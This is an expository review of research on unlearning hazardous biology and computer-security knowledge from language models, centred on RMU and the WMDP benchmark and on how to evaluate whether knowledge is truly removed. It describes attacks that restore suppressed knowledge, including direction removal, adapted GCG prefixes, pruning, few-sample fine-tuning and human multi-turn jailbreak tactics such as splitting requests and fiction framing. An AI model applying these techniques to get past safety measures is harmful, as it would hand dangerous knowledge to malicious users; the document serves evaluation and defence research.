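M(t) is the list of activations that the model in training computes for token t, and M₀(t) is the original model's list for the same token. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed during training, and the constant c sets the length of the target vector c·u. The double bars with the small 2 give a vector's squared length. The forget loss is lowest when every token of hazardous text produces the same activations, c·u. The retain loss is lowest when the activations for harmless text don't change.

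For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200, and updated only the feed-forward weights in layers 5, 6 and 7 of the model's 32. The two losses control only whether the later layers receive usable input when the text is hazardous. Neither depends on whether the model could still state a hazardous fact.

The first release of the paper called the method CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). CUT steered activations towards a direction associated with being a novice in the subject, which suggested that unlearning made the model think like someone who had never studied it. Li and colleagues then found that a random vector of the same length was just as effective, because CUT worked by making activations so large that later layers had trouble processing them. They simplified the method and renamed it RMU, but the revised paper still uses the name CUT in its abstract and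 introduction.

Figures from both versions of the paper are in circulation. The revised paper reports that RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while an earlier version gave 65.5% and 29.3%. The revised paper also keeps a few results from the first release, including its only test of relearning, so those results are for CUT.

Li and colleagues collected retain sets on general biology and computer security but used Wikipedia text as the retain set instead, because RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. The training therefore included no examples of harmless biology to preserve, which probably explains why Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions halved. RMU also damaged related knowledge when they used it to remove law from Zephyr. Accuracy on the law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and accuracy on jurisprudence,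 which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics did much less damage to econometrics, where accuracy fell from 45.6% to 41.2%.

### The claims made for RMU in 2024

The table gives the revised paper's main results before and after RMU. MT-Bench is a conversation test in which GPT-4 grades the replies.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | MT-Bench |
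|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr all lowered WMDP accuracy less than RMU did and lowered MMLU accuracy more. The best of them, SCRUB, left biology accuracy at 43.8% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 7 points. RMU was an advance in lowering the scores that people measured at the time.

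Li and colleagues also made two claims about robustness, the first based on linear probes. They trained a classifier at each layer to pick the right option from the unlearned model's activations, using half of the WMDP questions for training and half for testing. Accuracy was only slightly above chance at every layer. They concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

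The second robustness claim for RMU was based on GCG, an automated search for an adversarial string. The test used one biology question and one computer-security question, each stripped of its answer options and reworded until the original Yi-34B refused to answer. GCG then searched for a 20-token string that would make the model answer. The original model answered after fewer than 50 steps. The RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a high-end graphics processor.

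Li and colleagues call their two-question test a qualitative experiment and describe the result as a signal of resilience, but in their introduction they claim that adversarial attacks cannot recover the unlearned knowledge. Two questions are far too few to support that claim, because an attack that worked on half of all questions would fail on both a quarter of the time.

*The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning* concedes that someone with the weights could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, but considers this outside its threat model. After computer security knowledge was unlearned from Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr, fine-tuning on the forget set restored its WMDP score. The paper's remark that RMU may obfuscate knowledge is also hard to reconcile with its conclusions from the probes.

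### Why GCG found nothing

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out why GCG fails against RMU. They assume that unlearning has succeeded, so that the activations at the chosen layer for any hazardous text are

h = c·u + ε

where ε is a small error that varies with the text. GCG chooses candidate tokens by the gradient of the loss, and any effect of a swap on the loss has to pass through h. Since c and u stay fixed whatever the prompt contains, only ε can respond to a swap. Dang and colleagues argue that the gradient therefore approaches zero as ε does, so GCG gets no useful information about which tokens to try.

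If the gradient is uninformative, running the model on each candidate string is unlikely to make the search succeed. The candidates are then close to random picks from millions of possible swaps, and their losses will barely differ because the later layers receive nearly the same input each time.

The derivation has a gap, because an error can be small and still change quickly from one token to the next, so its gradient need not be small. Dang and colleagues support the argument with Li and colleagues' experiment on two questions, and report no new attack in their main text. The explanation is still plausible. Łucki and colleagues warn that noise in the activations disrupts standard versions of GCG, so testing with GCG can make noise-based unlearning look more robust than it is.

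Dang and colleagues' conclusion that RMU erases knowledge and prevents it from resurfacing under attack is harder to accept, because their analysis concerns only the attacker's search. If the gradients are useless, a search that depends on them will fail whether or not a working string exists. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers call this gradient masking and treat it as a reason to distrust a good robustness score. The proper response is to use a search that does not depend on the masked gradients.

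The same analysis explains why RMU models score close to 25%. If the activations on hazardous text are nearly constant from layer 7 onwards, so are the logits for the letters A to D, and the model's choice hardly depends on the question. Dang and colleagues tested a related prediction by having the original and unlearned Zephyr generate 30 tokens for each of WMDP's 3,260 biology and computer-security questions. The highest logit at each step was generally lower in the unlearned model, so it was less confident in its output.

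Dang and colleagues also found that, with c at 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not later. Activations grow longer as they pass through the model, and from about layer 11 they were already longer than 6.5, so the training failed to change them. Dang and colleagues fixed this by setting c to a multiple of the activations' original length. At layer 7, this version lowered Zephyr's biology accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for their own run of RMU, and lowered MMLU accuracy by almost 2 points more. The lower biology accuracy comes from stronger noise, so it is not evidence that the model holds less knowledge.

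### Removing a single direction

If RMU adds the same vector to the activations for all hazardous text, an attacker who finds that vector can subtract it. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai tried this in July 2024 in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to Łucki and colleagues, removing one direction from the activations at every layer raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 54.2%, which is 24 points above its score without an attack and about 10 points below the original model's.

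The recovery also suggests that the error term ε carried a good deal of information about the question, and was not the random noise that Dang and colleagues assume. If it were only noise, removing the added vector would have left the later layers with nothing to work with. RMU therefore masked the original activations without replacing them.

This attack requires access to the weights, which Li and colleagues had excluded from their threat model. It disproved the conclusion they drew from the probes, but it did not show whether someone who could only chat with the model could extract hazardous knowledge from it.

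### Human testers with a chat window

Li, Han and colleagues, who work mostly at Scale AI, compared human testers with six automated attacks on 43 open-ended WMDP biology questions. Over 240 hours, using only a chat window, the humans achieved a success rate 39.6 percentage points higher than the best single automated attack and 25.6 points higher than all six combined, counting a question as recovered if any of the six succeeded.

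With 43 questions, 25.6 points is 11 questions. The first difference means the testers recovered answers to at least 17 of the 43, even if the best automated attack recovered none. Of their successful conversations, 85.7% needed more than one turn. Typical tactics in the wider study included splitting the request into harmless questions, hiding it in harmless material, and presenting it as fiction.

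Most of the testers had no background in biology, and the group couldn't produce successful attacks within the 30 minutes allowed elsewhere in the study, so the researchers removed the time limit and let them choose which questions to attempt. Successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average. At that speed, recovering all 43 questions would have taken less than 15 of the 240 hours, so most of the time apparently went on failed attempts. The testers also had a lower success rate than they did against any of the four defences against harmful requests that they tested. Li, Han and colleagues suspect that testers with expertise in biology would do better.

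The automated attacks were easy to beat in this case. The researchers ran all six with default settings, and GCG was known to do badly against RMU, probably because its gradients were uninformative. They also caution against comparing the human and automated attacks directly, because the humans had many turns and could choose the temperature, while the automated attacks had one turn.

The study doesn't compare the testers' success on the RMU model with their success on the original model, so it doesn't show how much of the removed knowledge they recovered. But the result is direct evidence against the claim that unlearned models stay safe when attacked, because the testers had less access than the API customers for whom Li and colleagues designed RMU.

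### Five ways of undoing RMU

Łucki and colleagues then attacked RMU with access to the model's weights. They compared the RMU version of Zephyr that the Center for AI Safety had published with two versions they had trained on the same hazardous topics. One used NPO with a retain loss, and the other used DPO (direct preference optimization), a common way to train a model to refuse. For DPO, GPT-4 wrote questions from the WMDP texts, and the training rewarded one of 80 refusals over the correct answer. DPO served as the control because refusal training is not expected to remove knowledge.

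The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, scored by letter. The original Zephyr scored 64.4% on these and 58.1% on MMLU.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Pruning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adapted GCG prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing directions | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
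| Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| MMLU without an attack | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

Without an attack, the three models were almost indistinguishable. Every attack except the logit lens recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the model trained only to refuse, even though RMU is designed to remove knowledge.

*Removing directions* extends Arditi and Chughtai's method. Łucki and colleagues ran the original and unlearned models on questions about the forget set, averaged the output of each layer, and took the difference between the two averages as that layer's unlearning direction. They then removed each layer's direction while the unlearned model ran. Allowing a separate direction for each layer raised accuracy from 54.2% to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's score. MMLU accuracy stayed at 57.3%. The attack did not change the weights,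 so they must already have contained everything needed to answer the questions.

The adapted GCG prefix got around the masked gradients. Łucki and colleagues reasoned that RMU adds noise once the model detects hazardous text, and that the noise then persists, so a string placed after the question comes too late to prevent it. They therefore optimised a string to go before the question and keep the model from detecting the topic, giving more weight to the loss on the prompt's early tokens. They optimised it on six WMDP questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned one had not. A single string raised accuracy across the benchmark to 53.9%. The string may carry some information from those six questions, but they don't contain the answers to the other 1,267.

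The derivation by Dang and colleagues does not apply here, because the adapted prefix breaks its assumption that the activations are close to c·u. That assumption holds only while the model identifies the text as hazardous.

*Pruning* deletes weights by setting them to zero. Łucki and colleagues scored each weight by its importance on the hazardous texts and on MMLU, and deleted those that mattered only for the hazardous texts. After RMU, these were mostly weights that suppressed the knowledge. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its accuracy on WMDP to 54.0%. The corresponding shares were 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. Deleting weights is very unlikely to teach a model biology, so the recovered accuracy is evidence that the knowledge was still in the model.

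*Fine-tuning* tests how close the model is to its former state. Ten retain-set samples restored about 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, compared with 80% for DPO and 66% for NPO. None of the three models lost more than 2 points on MMLU. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three recovered completely. Five forget-set samples did about as well as ten retain-set samples on RMU and DPO, and worse on NPO. Those five samples could in principle teach the model something, but they can't cover a benchmark of 1,273 questions.

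### Why probes and the logit lens missed it

Linear probes and the logit lens can read only what the model has computed. In the original Zephyr, the logit lens can first decode correct answers around layer 19. RMU disrupts the computation at layer 7, so the answer does not appear at any layer, even though the weights in layers 8 to 32 that would have produced it are unchanged.

Refusal training leaves more of the computation in place. The DPO model still computes the answer in its middle layers and suppresses it later, so the lens recovers 48.2% at the best layer in the main results (Łucki and colleagues give 56% in their discussion).

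### How much better NPO did

NPO was the most robust under nearly every attack that altered the model or its input. Łucki and colleagues call this a sign of deep unlearning, and suggest that methods related to gradient ascent may be promising for removing hazardous knowledge from the weights.

The first of three reasons for caution is that the NPO model had lost 6 points on MMLU before any attack, compared with 1 point for RMU. This general damage may account for some of the accuracy that the attacks failed to restore, since no elicitation method would be expected to repair it. But the DPO model lost even more on MMLU and still recovered more of its biology accuracy, so damage can't be the whole explanation.

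The attacks may also suit NPO less well. Removing directions from the NPO model lowered its MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, but doing the same to the RMU model did not change its score. When an attack harms a model's general abilities, the result is likely to understate how much hazardous knowledge the model has. RMU is easy to attack this way because its training objective pushes activations on hazardous text in one direction, while NPO's objective does not specify such a direction.

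NPO's advantage over RMU disappeared with more fine-tuning. Training on 1,000 retain-set samples fully restored the NPO model's knowledge too, so the knowledge had become harder to reach but was still there. The advantage also depends on the test, since NPO held up worse than RMU in Pan and Wang's second-attempt tests.

### Accuracy without conversation

Łucki and colleagues found that an RMU model may be unable to write a sentence about biology even after a successful attack. RMU models normally write gibberish when a prompt touches on hazardous topics. Some adapted GCG prefixes restored fluent replies to WMDP questions, but the replies were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that recovered the most accuracy did not necessarily restore the model's ability to converse.

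If a developer claims that RMU removed the knowledge, a score of 53.9% refutes the claim, because a model without the knowledge could not choose the right letter so often. If the developer claims only that an attacker gets no practical help, the score is weak evidence against the claim, because an attacker wants an explanation rather than a letter, and a fluent but wrong explanation may even hinder them.

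The human testers fill part of this gap, because they asked questions that required written answers and graded the replies by hand. Someone with the weights also has better options than a prefix. Removing directions or fine-tuning on a few harmless samples restored nearly all the multiple-choice accuracy and left MMLU scores intact, though multiple-choice scores don't measure how well those models write.

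### Black-box tests and weak tests

Łucki and colleagues conclude that black-box evaluation is not enough to test unlearning. They point out that black-box tests of RMU had failed to elicit the knowledge, but that they recovered all of it when they had access to the weights.

The robustness tests that RMU passed in 2024 were weak mainly because nobody had adapted them to the defence. Two of them already used the model's internals, since GCG needs gradients and linear probes need activations. But GCG relied on gradients that RMU had made useless, and the probes looked for an answer that RMU had kept the model from computing. Testers at Scale AI had only a chat window, but they could change their approach after each failed reply, and they recovered answers to at least 17 of 43 questions. Łucki and colleagues likewise redesigned their attacks around what RMU does.

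Access to the weights still made recovering the knowledge much easier and the result more certain. The testers needed 240 hours and recovered only part of the material. Fine-tuning on ten samples takes very little computation and can be checked on the whole benchmark, so an evaluator who has the weights has little reason not to use them.

Łucki and colleagues argue that unlearning methods are no different from refusal training. They have good evidence that the same kinds of attack defeat both, but the two still behave differently under weaker attacks, as the logit lens shows. Ordinary users also see a difference, since a refusal makes clear that the model won't help, whereas an RMU model produces nonsense.

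### RMU in later tests

Results from 2026 tests of RMU differ according to what the model had to forget. Pan and Wang, and Diamant and colleagues, found that questions and conversation alone still recover little of the knowledge tested by WMDP.

RMU can do much worse at removing a short list of facts. It failed when the questions were reversed in the Challenger tests by Peleg and colleagues, and its results on TOFU were mixed.

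A likely reason for the difference is that RMU protects a topic only as far as the model recognises it. Li and colleagues trained on many research papers, which would teach the model to react to almost anything that sounds like dangerous biology. Training on a few dozen questions about one event teaches it to react to much less, so a question about the event from a different angle still gets answered.

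Harmless prompts that mention a virus can also set off the noise. If a developer widens the range of text that triggers it, the model will block more reworded questions but also give bad answers to more harmless ones. Whether the range is wide or narrow, the noise only blocks access to knowledge the model still has, and the adapted prefix got past it on WMDP, where the range was wide.

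## Telling retained knowledge from knowledge supplied by the test

Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9% by putting an optimised string before each question. The higher score alone does not show whether unlearning failed. It did fail if the string brought out answers that the weights still held. But if the string supplied the answers, or hints that made them easier to guess, the score is no evidence against unlearning.

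Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many published tests can't distinguish knowledge the model retained from knowledge the test supplied. They conclude that attacks that optimise a prompt and attacks that fine-tune the model can both add information. They argue that the evidence that unlearning fails is therefore weaker than it looks, but they don't claim that unlearning works.

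### How much a string could carry

For optimised strings, the argument starts with a count of bits. Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. WMDP has about 1,300 biology questions, and the attacked model answered about 55% of them correctly, so a list of those answers would take

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

Zephyr's vocabulary has nearly 32,000 tokens, so each token in the string can carry up to log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits. A string of 100 tokens can carry

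100 × 15 ≈ 1,500 bits

The string is therefore just long enough to hold every answer that the attack recovered.

A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. According to rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect copies, the shortest message that would lift such a model to 53.9% on 1,273 questions is about 350 bits, or 23 tokens. Łucki and colleagues set a minimum length of 100 tokens for their strings, which is more than enough to hold that message.

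Capacity is only an upper limit, because the string can hold the answers only if the search that produced it had access to them. The search used six questions, and for each one it looked for a string that made the unlearned model imitate the original Zephyr's reply and activations. It therefore drew on a model that had the knowledge, but only on that model's responses to six prompts, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The correct letter for any other question depends on the order in which the options are listed, so the original model's responses to those six questions are very unlikely to reveal it.

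It is therefore implausible that the string contains a hidden answer key, but it could supply a shortcut. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% in O'Brien and colleagues' count. A string that nudged the model towards that rule would need only a few bits and no biological information, and it could account for much of the rise. Counting bits can therefore overestimate the risk from a long string that contains nothing useful, or underestimate it when a short string contains a very useful hint.

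For RMU, other attacks make the shortcut unlikely to be the main explanation. Łucki and colleagues also computed unlearning directions without the original model, by comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on Wikipedia text or on MMLU questions. Removing these directions raised accuracy to 52.5% and 54.6%, respectively. The procedure does not reward correct answers or long options, so the knowledge almost certainly came from the weights.

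Feng and colleagues also cite the fine-tuning result for RMU, but they attribute the 62.4% score to training on five retain-set samples. In Łucki and colleagues' table, that score comes from five forget-set samples, which could have taught the model some of the tested knowledge. The error doesn't change the conclusion about RMU, because training on ten retain-set samples produced a score almost as high.

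### A string that helped a model nobody had unlearned

Feng and colleagues tested directly whether optimising a prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on WMDP's biology test questions until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to optimise a string on the overfitted model. When they gave this string to the ordinary Llama model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, about 177 more correct answers. They take this as support for the view that prompt optimisation can inject such knowledge.

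The objection about the six questions applies here too. The overfitted model had the answers in its weights, but the search scored the string only by its effect on seven questions, whose answers take 14 bits to encode. It is hard to see how the other memorised answers could have got into the string.

The ordinary Llama model also had knowledge of biology from its main training. Small models often handle the multiple-choice format badly, so a string could raise the model's score by helping it convert that knowledge into the right letter. A preference for long options could also raise the score. Better elicitation or a shortcut seems more likely than an injected answer key, but the experiment doesn't settle the matter.

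Two further tests would help show whether the string recovers retained knowledge or supplies the answers. Shuffling the options would break a string that encodes answer letters but have little effect on one that improves recall. Optimising a second string on the ordinary model, with the same seven questions, would show whether the overfitted answers made any difference.

An optimised string added 14 points to a model from which nobody had removed anything. Even if no answers passed through the string, some of the 24 points that the RMU model regained may therefore be a general gain of the same kind. The evaluator can check this by optimising a string for the original model with equal effort. If the original Zephyr rose from 64.4% to 75%, for example, the RMU model's 53.9% would be a less complete recovery than it appears.

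### When training on some facts helps with others

Fine-tuning can supply a model with far more information than an adversarial string can. Ten training samples of up to 1,024 tokens each can carry about 150,000 bits. Evaluators therefore control what the samples are about. Łucki and colleagues, for example, allow only data with little or no mutual information with the target knowledge.

Feng and colleagues tested whether data that seems unrelated really is. They wrote a multiple-choice version of TOFU with ten questions on each author, and used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model that can't have known anything about these authors because it was released before TOFU existed. Fine-tuning it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on held-out questions. They conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations, patterns that let a model do well on some authors after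 training on others.

Feng and colleagues don't identify the patterns. Fine-tuning may have taught a weak model to answer in the required format, or the right options may differ in style from the wrong ones. The names of TOFU's fictitious authors also hint at their countries. The split between training and held-out questions may also be responsible. Feng and colleagues treat the held-out questions as being about different people, which is true only if they kept all ten questions about each author on the same side.

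A model with no knowledge of the forget set can gain from this kind of fine-tuning, so evaluators need to fine-tune a reference model in the same way.

The choice of training data can also hide retained knowledge. Feng and colleagues took one model unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions and another unlearned with RMU on full documents, and fine-tuned each on retain-set data in both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer samples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An evaluator who doesn't know which format the developer used may choose the wrong one, see little recovery and conclude too early that the knowledge is gone.

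### Testing on facts that the attacker never saw

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that allows plenty of fine-tuning and still limits re-teaching. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the developer had trained the model on that date and then unlearned it. If the weights after unlearning would be no different in any predictable way, the information is gone. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning process, removal is complete when

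I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. The definition covers only answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so they estimate it with an attack called retraining on T:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that reveal almost nothing about one another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into a set T, which the attacker receives, and a set V, which the attacker never sees.
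4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

The unlearning covered both T and V, so if it taught the model a general habit of withholding these facts, training on T may break the habit for V as well. If it destroyed the facts, training on T shouldn't recover those in V, because T doesn't contain them.

In each run, T had 628 questions and V had 157. Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. They ran unlearning on plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the result would not depend on one format. They compared RMU, GradDiff and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, and allowed each method to lower retain-set accuracy by at most 5%. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining.

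| Facts | How Deeb and Roger kept them independent | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of major events in the twentieth century | One date reveals little about another | Above 88% for all three methods |
| MMLU questions | T and V come from different groups of subjects | Above 88% for all three methods |
| WMDP biology and computer security | They cut 3,260 questions to 785 by removing near-duplicates and questions that test a skill | Above 88% for all three methods |
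| Birth years of invented people | They drew names and years at random, then fine-tuned the model on them | High for RMU, below 35% for the other two |

The first three rows are strong evidence that the knowledge survived. Retraining also brought back most of the forgotten dates when RMU was strengthened until accuracy on the retain set, which tests other abilities, had fallen to 25%.

The recovery rate includes lucky guesses, however, so it is likely to stay well above zero even when no knowledge remains. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate is 88%, but it falls to 80% if the 25% expected from guessing is subtracted from both scores. An original model that knew nearly all the birth years would score close to 100%, so a model that had never seen them would still have a recovery rate of at least 25%. The figure "below 35%" is therefore close to what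 a model with no knowledge of the birth years would get.

As a control, Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen the birth years, and its best accuracy was 31.2%. This is slightly above chance, partly because they tried six learning rates and six training lengths and kept the best result. The control confirms that, for birth years, retraining on T doesn't teach the model V.

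It doesn't confirm this for the other three sets. Facts can be independent while their questions share a pattern. Training a model on 628 WMDP questions may teach it that the longest option is often right. Comparing the result with the original model after the same retraining only partly corrects for this, because a model that already knows the answers gains less from the pattern. The 88% is too high for the pattern alone to explain, but giving the same retraining to a model that had never learned the facts would show how much the pattern contributed.

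Even the birth-year set was faulty at first, because a few names appeared twice with different birth years. On that version, retraining seemed to recover the information after unlearning. An ICLR reviewer asked about duplicate names, and after Deeb and Roger replaced them, retraining could no longer recover most of the information after GradDiff or training on wrong answers.

The contrast between the rows also supports the suspicion that facts taught by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, are easier to remove than facts from a model's main training. Deeb and Roger think fine-tuning may change a model only superficially, so later training can easily undo the change. They had only one fine-tuned dataset and leave the question open.

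Researchers checked that retraining can find hidden facts by building a model that certainly had some. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, reaching 98% accuracy, then unlearned some of those years by training only the second half. The facts had to remain in the first half, which unlearning never touched. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned years and was 82% on the years the model was meant to keep. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned years to 83%.

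A failed attempt at retraining does not prove removal. If a method hid each fact in its own way, for example in different layers, retraining the model on T might not recover V. The design also doesn't work for skills, because nobody can split an ability such as writing code into hundreds of pieces that reveal nothing about one another.

### A ratio that limits what the prompt can supply

Optimised strings can also be too short to contain the answer. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this observation into a measure called the adversarial compression ratio. For a model M and a text y,

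ratio = length of y / length of the shortest prompt that makes M write y exactly

Both lengths are in tokens, and M uses greedy decoding. If a model has memorised a 24-token sentence and a 6-token prompt is enough to make it write the sentence, the ratio is 24/6 = 4. For a sentence of the same length that the model has never seen, the attacker may have to include the whole sentence in the prompt with an instruction to repeat it, say 30 tokens in all, which gives a ratio of 24/30 = 0.8. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text as memorised if the ratio is above 1, though they treat the threshold as a choice.

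The search for the prompt uses the full answer as its target, which would normally be the clearest case of injection. The limit on prompt length makes this acceptable. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 2⁷⁵ five-token prompts and about 2³⁰⁰ possible 20-token texts, so five-token prompts can produce almost none of those texts. If a five-token prompt does produce a 20-token sentence chosen in advance, the model must have supplied the rest of the information.

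But ordinary sentences are much more predictable than random tokens, so a model that merely writes good English might compress a sentence it has never seen. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for this with the open Pythia models and found no prompt shorter than its target for any of 100 random token strings, or for sentences from news articles published well after the models' training. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations.

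Nobody can try every prompt, so the search is approximate. It starts with five random tokens and improves them with up to 200 steps of GCG. If the model then writes the target text, the search drops one token and starts again. If it doesn't, the search adds five tokens and allows 20% more steps. This gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt that works, so the true ratio may be higher.

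The ratio is useful for testing unlearning because instructions and light training barely change it. Adding two optimised tokens to a request for a famous quote made a Llama 2 chat model write a particular quotation. When a system instruction told the model not to give famous quotes, an ordinary request failed, but nearly the same number of optimised tokens still worked. After 16 steps of gradient ascent on TOFU, Phi-1.5 could not complete any forget-set answer exactly, but a considerable share remained compressible. In Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model, almost as much of the text was compressible after unlearning as before.

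The ratio of output length to prompt length can mislead in a few cases. An instruction to count to 1,000 has a high ratio because a short prompt produces a long text, even though the model hasn't memorised a passage. A one-token answer can't have a ratio above 1, even if the model has memorised it, because the prompt needs at least one token too. The measure therefore suits copyrighted passages much better than dates or names.

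Feng and colleagues applied it to WMDP anyway, counting only the tokens they added after the question. The median ratio for written answers to biology questions was 2.50 for the original Zephyr, 1.25 after RMU and 1.58 after NPO. These ratios can't be compared with the threshold of 1, because the question also guides the model but its tokens aren't counted. On chemistry, which nobody had tried to make the model unlearn, the median was 1.67 for both the original and the RMU model.

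RMU's lower ratio may also come from a weak search. The added tokens followed the question, whereas Łucki and colleagues had to put theirs before it to get past RMU. Feng and colleagues recommend the ratio as a one-sided test, in which a text that is still memorised after unlearning shows that the unlearning failed, but a low ratio does not show that it succeeded.

### The same attack scored in several ways

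The answer format changes results as much as the attack does. With the optimised string, the RMU model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the biology questions, but only 26.3% of its answers were right when Feng and colleagues judged the text it wrote. They conclude that the string may raise multiple-choice accuracy without showing that the information is present.

That conclusion is too strong for RMU, which can leave a model unable to write about hazardous topics even when it picks the right multiple-choice answer. The 26.3% figure is better evidence about how much help an attacker would get than about what the weights contain.

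Fine-tuning attacks gave a similar split. Besides the letter, Feng and colleagues scored the text of each option by its average log-probability:

score of option a = (1 / length of a) × log p(a | question)

The model's choice is the option with the highest score. Fine-tuning tended to restore the original model's accuracy when each option was scored by its letter, but not when it was scored by its text, particularly for NPO.

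Even the ranking of methods depended on the format. Feng and colleagues optimised short suffixes for 100 questions from each part of WMDP and counted how many answers they recovered:

- When the model only had to prefer the right letter to the other three, RMU and NPO were slightly harder to attack than the original model.
- When the right letter had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, both were much harder to attack.
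- When the model had to write the answer, RMU was harder to attack than the original model, but NPO was easier.

The prompt format can matter as much. Łucki and colleagues first trained a refusal model only on prompts in chat format. It scored 28.7% on WMDP's biology questions in that format and 46.8% without it. One of their optimised strings produced scores of 51.4% in chat format and 31.2% without it. An evaluator who tested only one format could have concluded either that the model had the knowledge or that it lacked it.

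### A procedure for separating the two

These results suggest a procedure of five steps for any attack that trains a model or optimises its input.

The evaluator should give the attacker at most one part of the forget set and score the attack only on the rest. As with trained probes, the split has to keep each fact or author entirely on one side, and the evaluator should check for duplicates first. Singh and colleagues ran a test of this kind, and fine-tuning on parts of their forget set recovered little beyond those parts. This suggests that the model had relearned the supplied facts and recalled few others.

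Fine-tuning on data that can't contain the answers helps show whether a model retained the knowledge. Retain-set text or general web pages are the natural starting point, followed by text from another forgotten subject. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on WMDP's biology material recovered forgotten computer security knowledge, and vice versa. Biology papers can't teach computer security, so the knowledge must have been in the weights. Wikipedia samples recovered nothing in the same tests, but that is weak evidence of removal, since Doshi and Stickland recovered almost everything with longer training on ordinary web pages.

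**Attack the reference and original models in the same way.** The share of knowledge that survived is then roughly

(unlearned − reference) / (original − reference)

with all three scores taken after the attack. If these are 55%, 40% and 70%, about half the knowledge is still accessible. *UNO* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method for image generators, contains an example of the comparison. It fine-tunes each unlearned model and a retrained reference on the same 20 images for 50 steps, then compares how often they produce the forgotten content. On a collection of celebrity faces, every unlearned model regained more than the reference did, though other datasets gave different results and each figure comes from a single run.

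If a reference model is too expensive to train, the evaluator can use a model trained before the facts existed, like Phi-1.5 for TOFU, or a set of random facts like the birth years. These controls show how much knowledge an attack can supply, but only for the facts they cover.

A model that has collapsed can resist relearning without having lost the targeted knowledge in particular, so a low score after the attack also needs a check for general damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on eleven Llama-3.1-8B models unlearned on WMDP. The RMU model regained 27 points and a variant of RMU regained 30. The comparison needed a measure of general disruption for this reason.

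Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure how much information an attack puts into the model and set a limit, or injection budget, in advance, though they admit that counting bits is a rough measure. A useful statement of the budget would give the length of the string or training data, the number of forget-set questions and answers the attacker used, and whether the search used the original model.

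Evaluators can also sometimes rule out an answer key by counting bits. An optimised string shorter than about 23 tokens can't hold enough answer letters to take a guessing model to 53.9% on WMDP's biology questions, so a ten-token string that reached this score couldn't be working as an answer key. The model could still be using a shortcut, so evaluators should also shuffle the options and remove questions that a model can answer without reading the question.

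Feng and colleagues call for a table that reports leakage for the original and unlearned models separately by answer format: letters, option text and free writing. The table should also include the reference model, because its chance of guessing correctly varies by format.

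## Audits that combine many attacks

Careful controls help evaluators interpret the result of one attack, but not choose which attacks to run. A method that resists one attack can fail against another, as RMU did when it passed linear probes but then failed once attackers altered the model's activations. Some researchers therefore run an audit battery, a fixed set of different attacks, on the same unlearned model and report the results together.

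### Eight tests of the Harry Potter model

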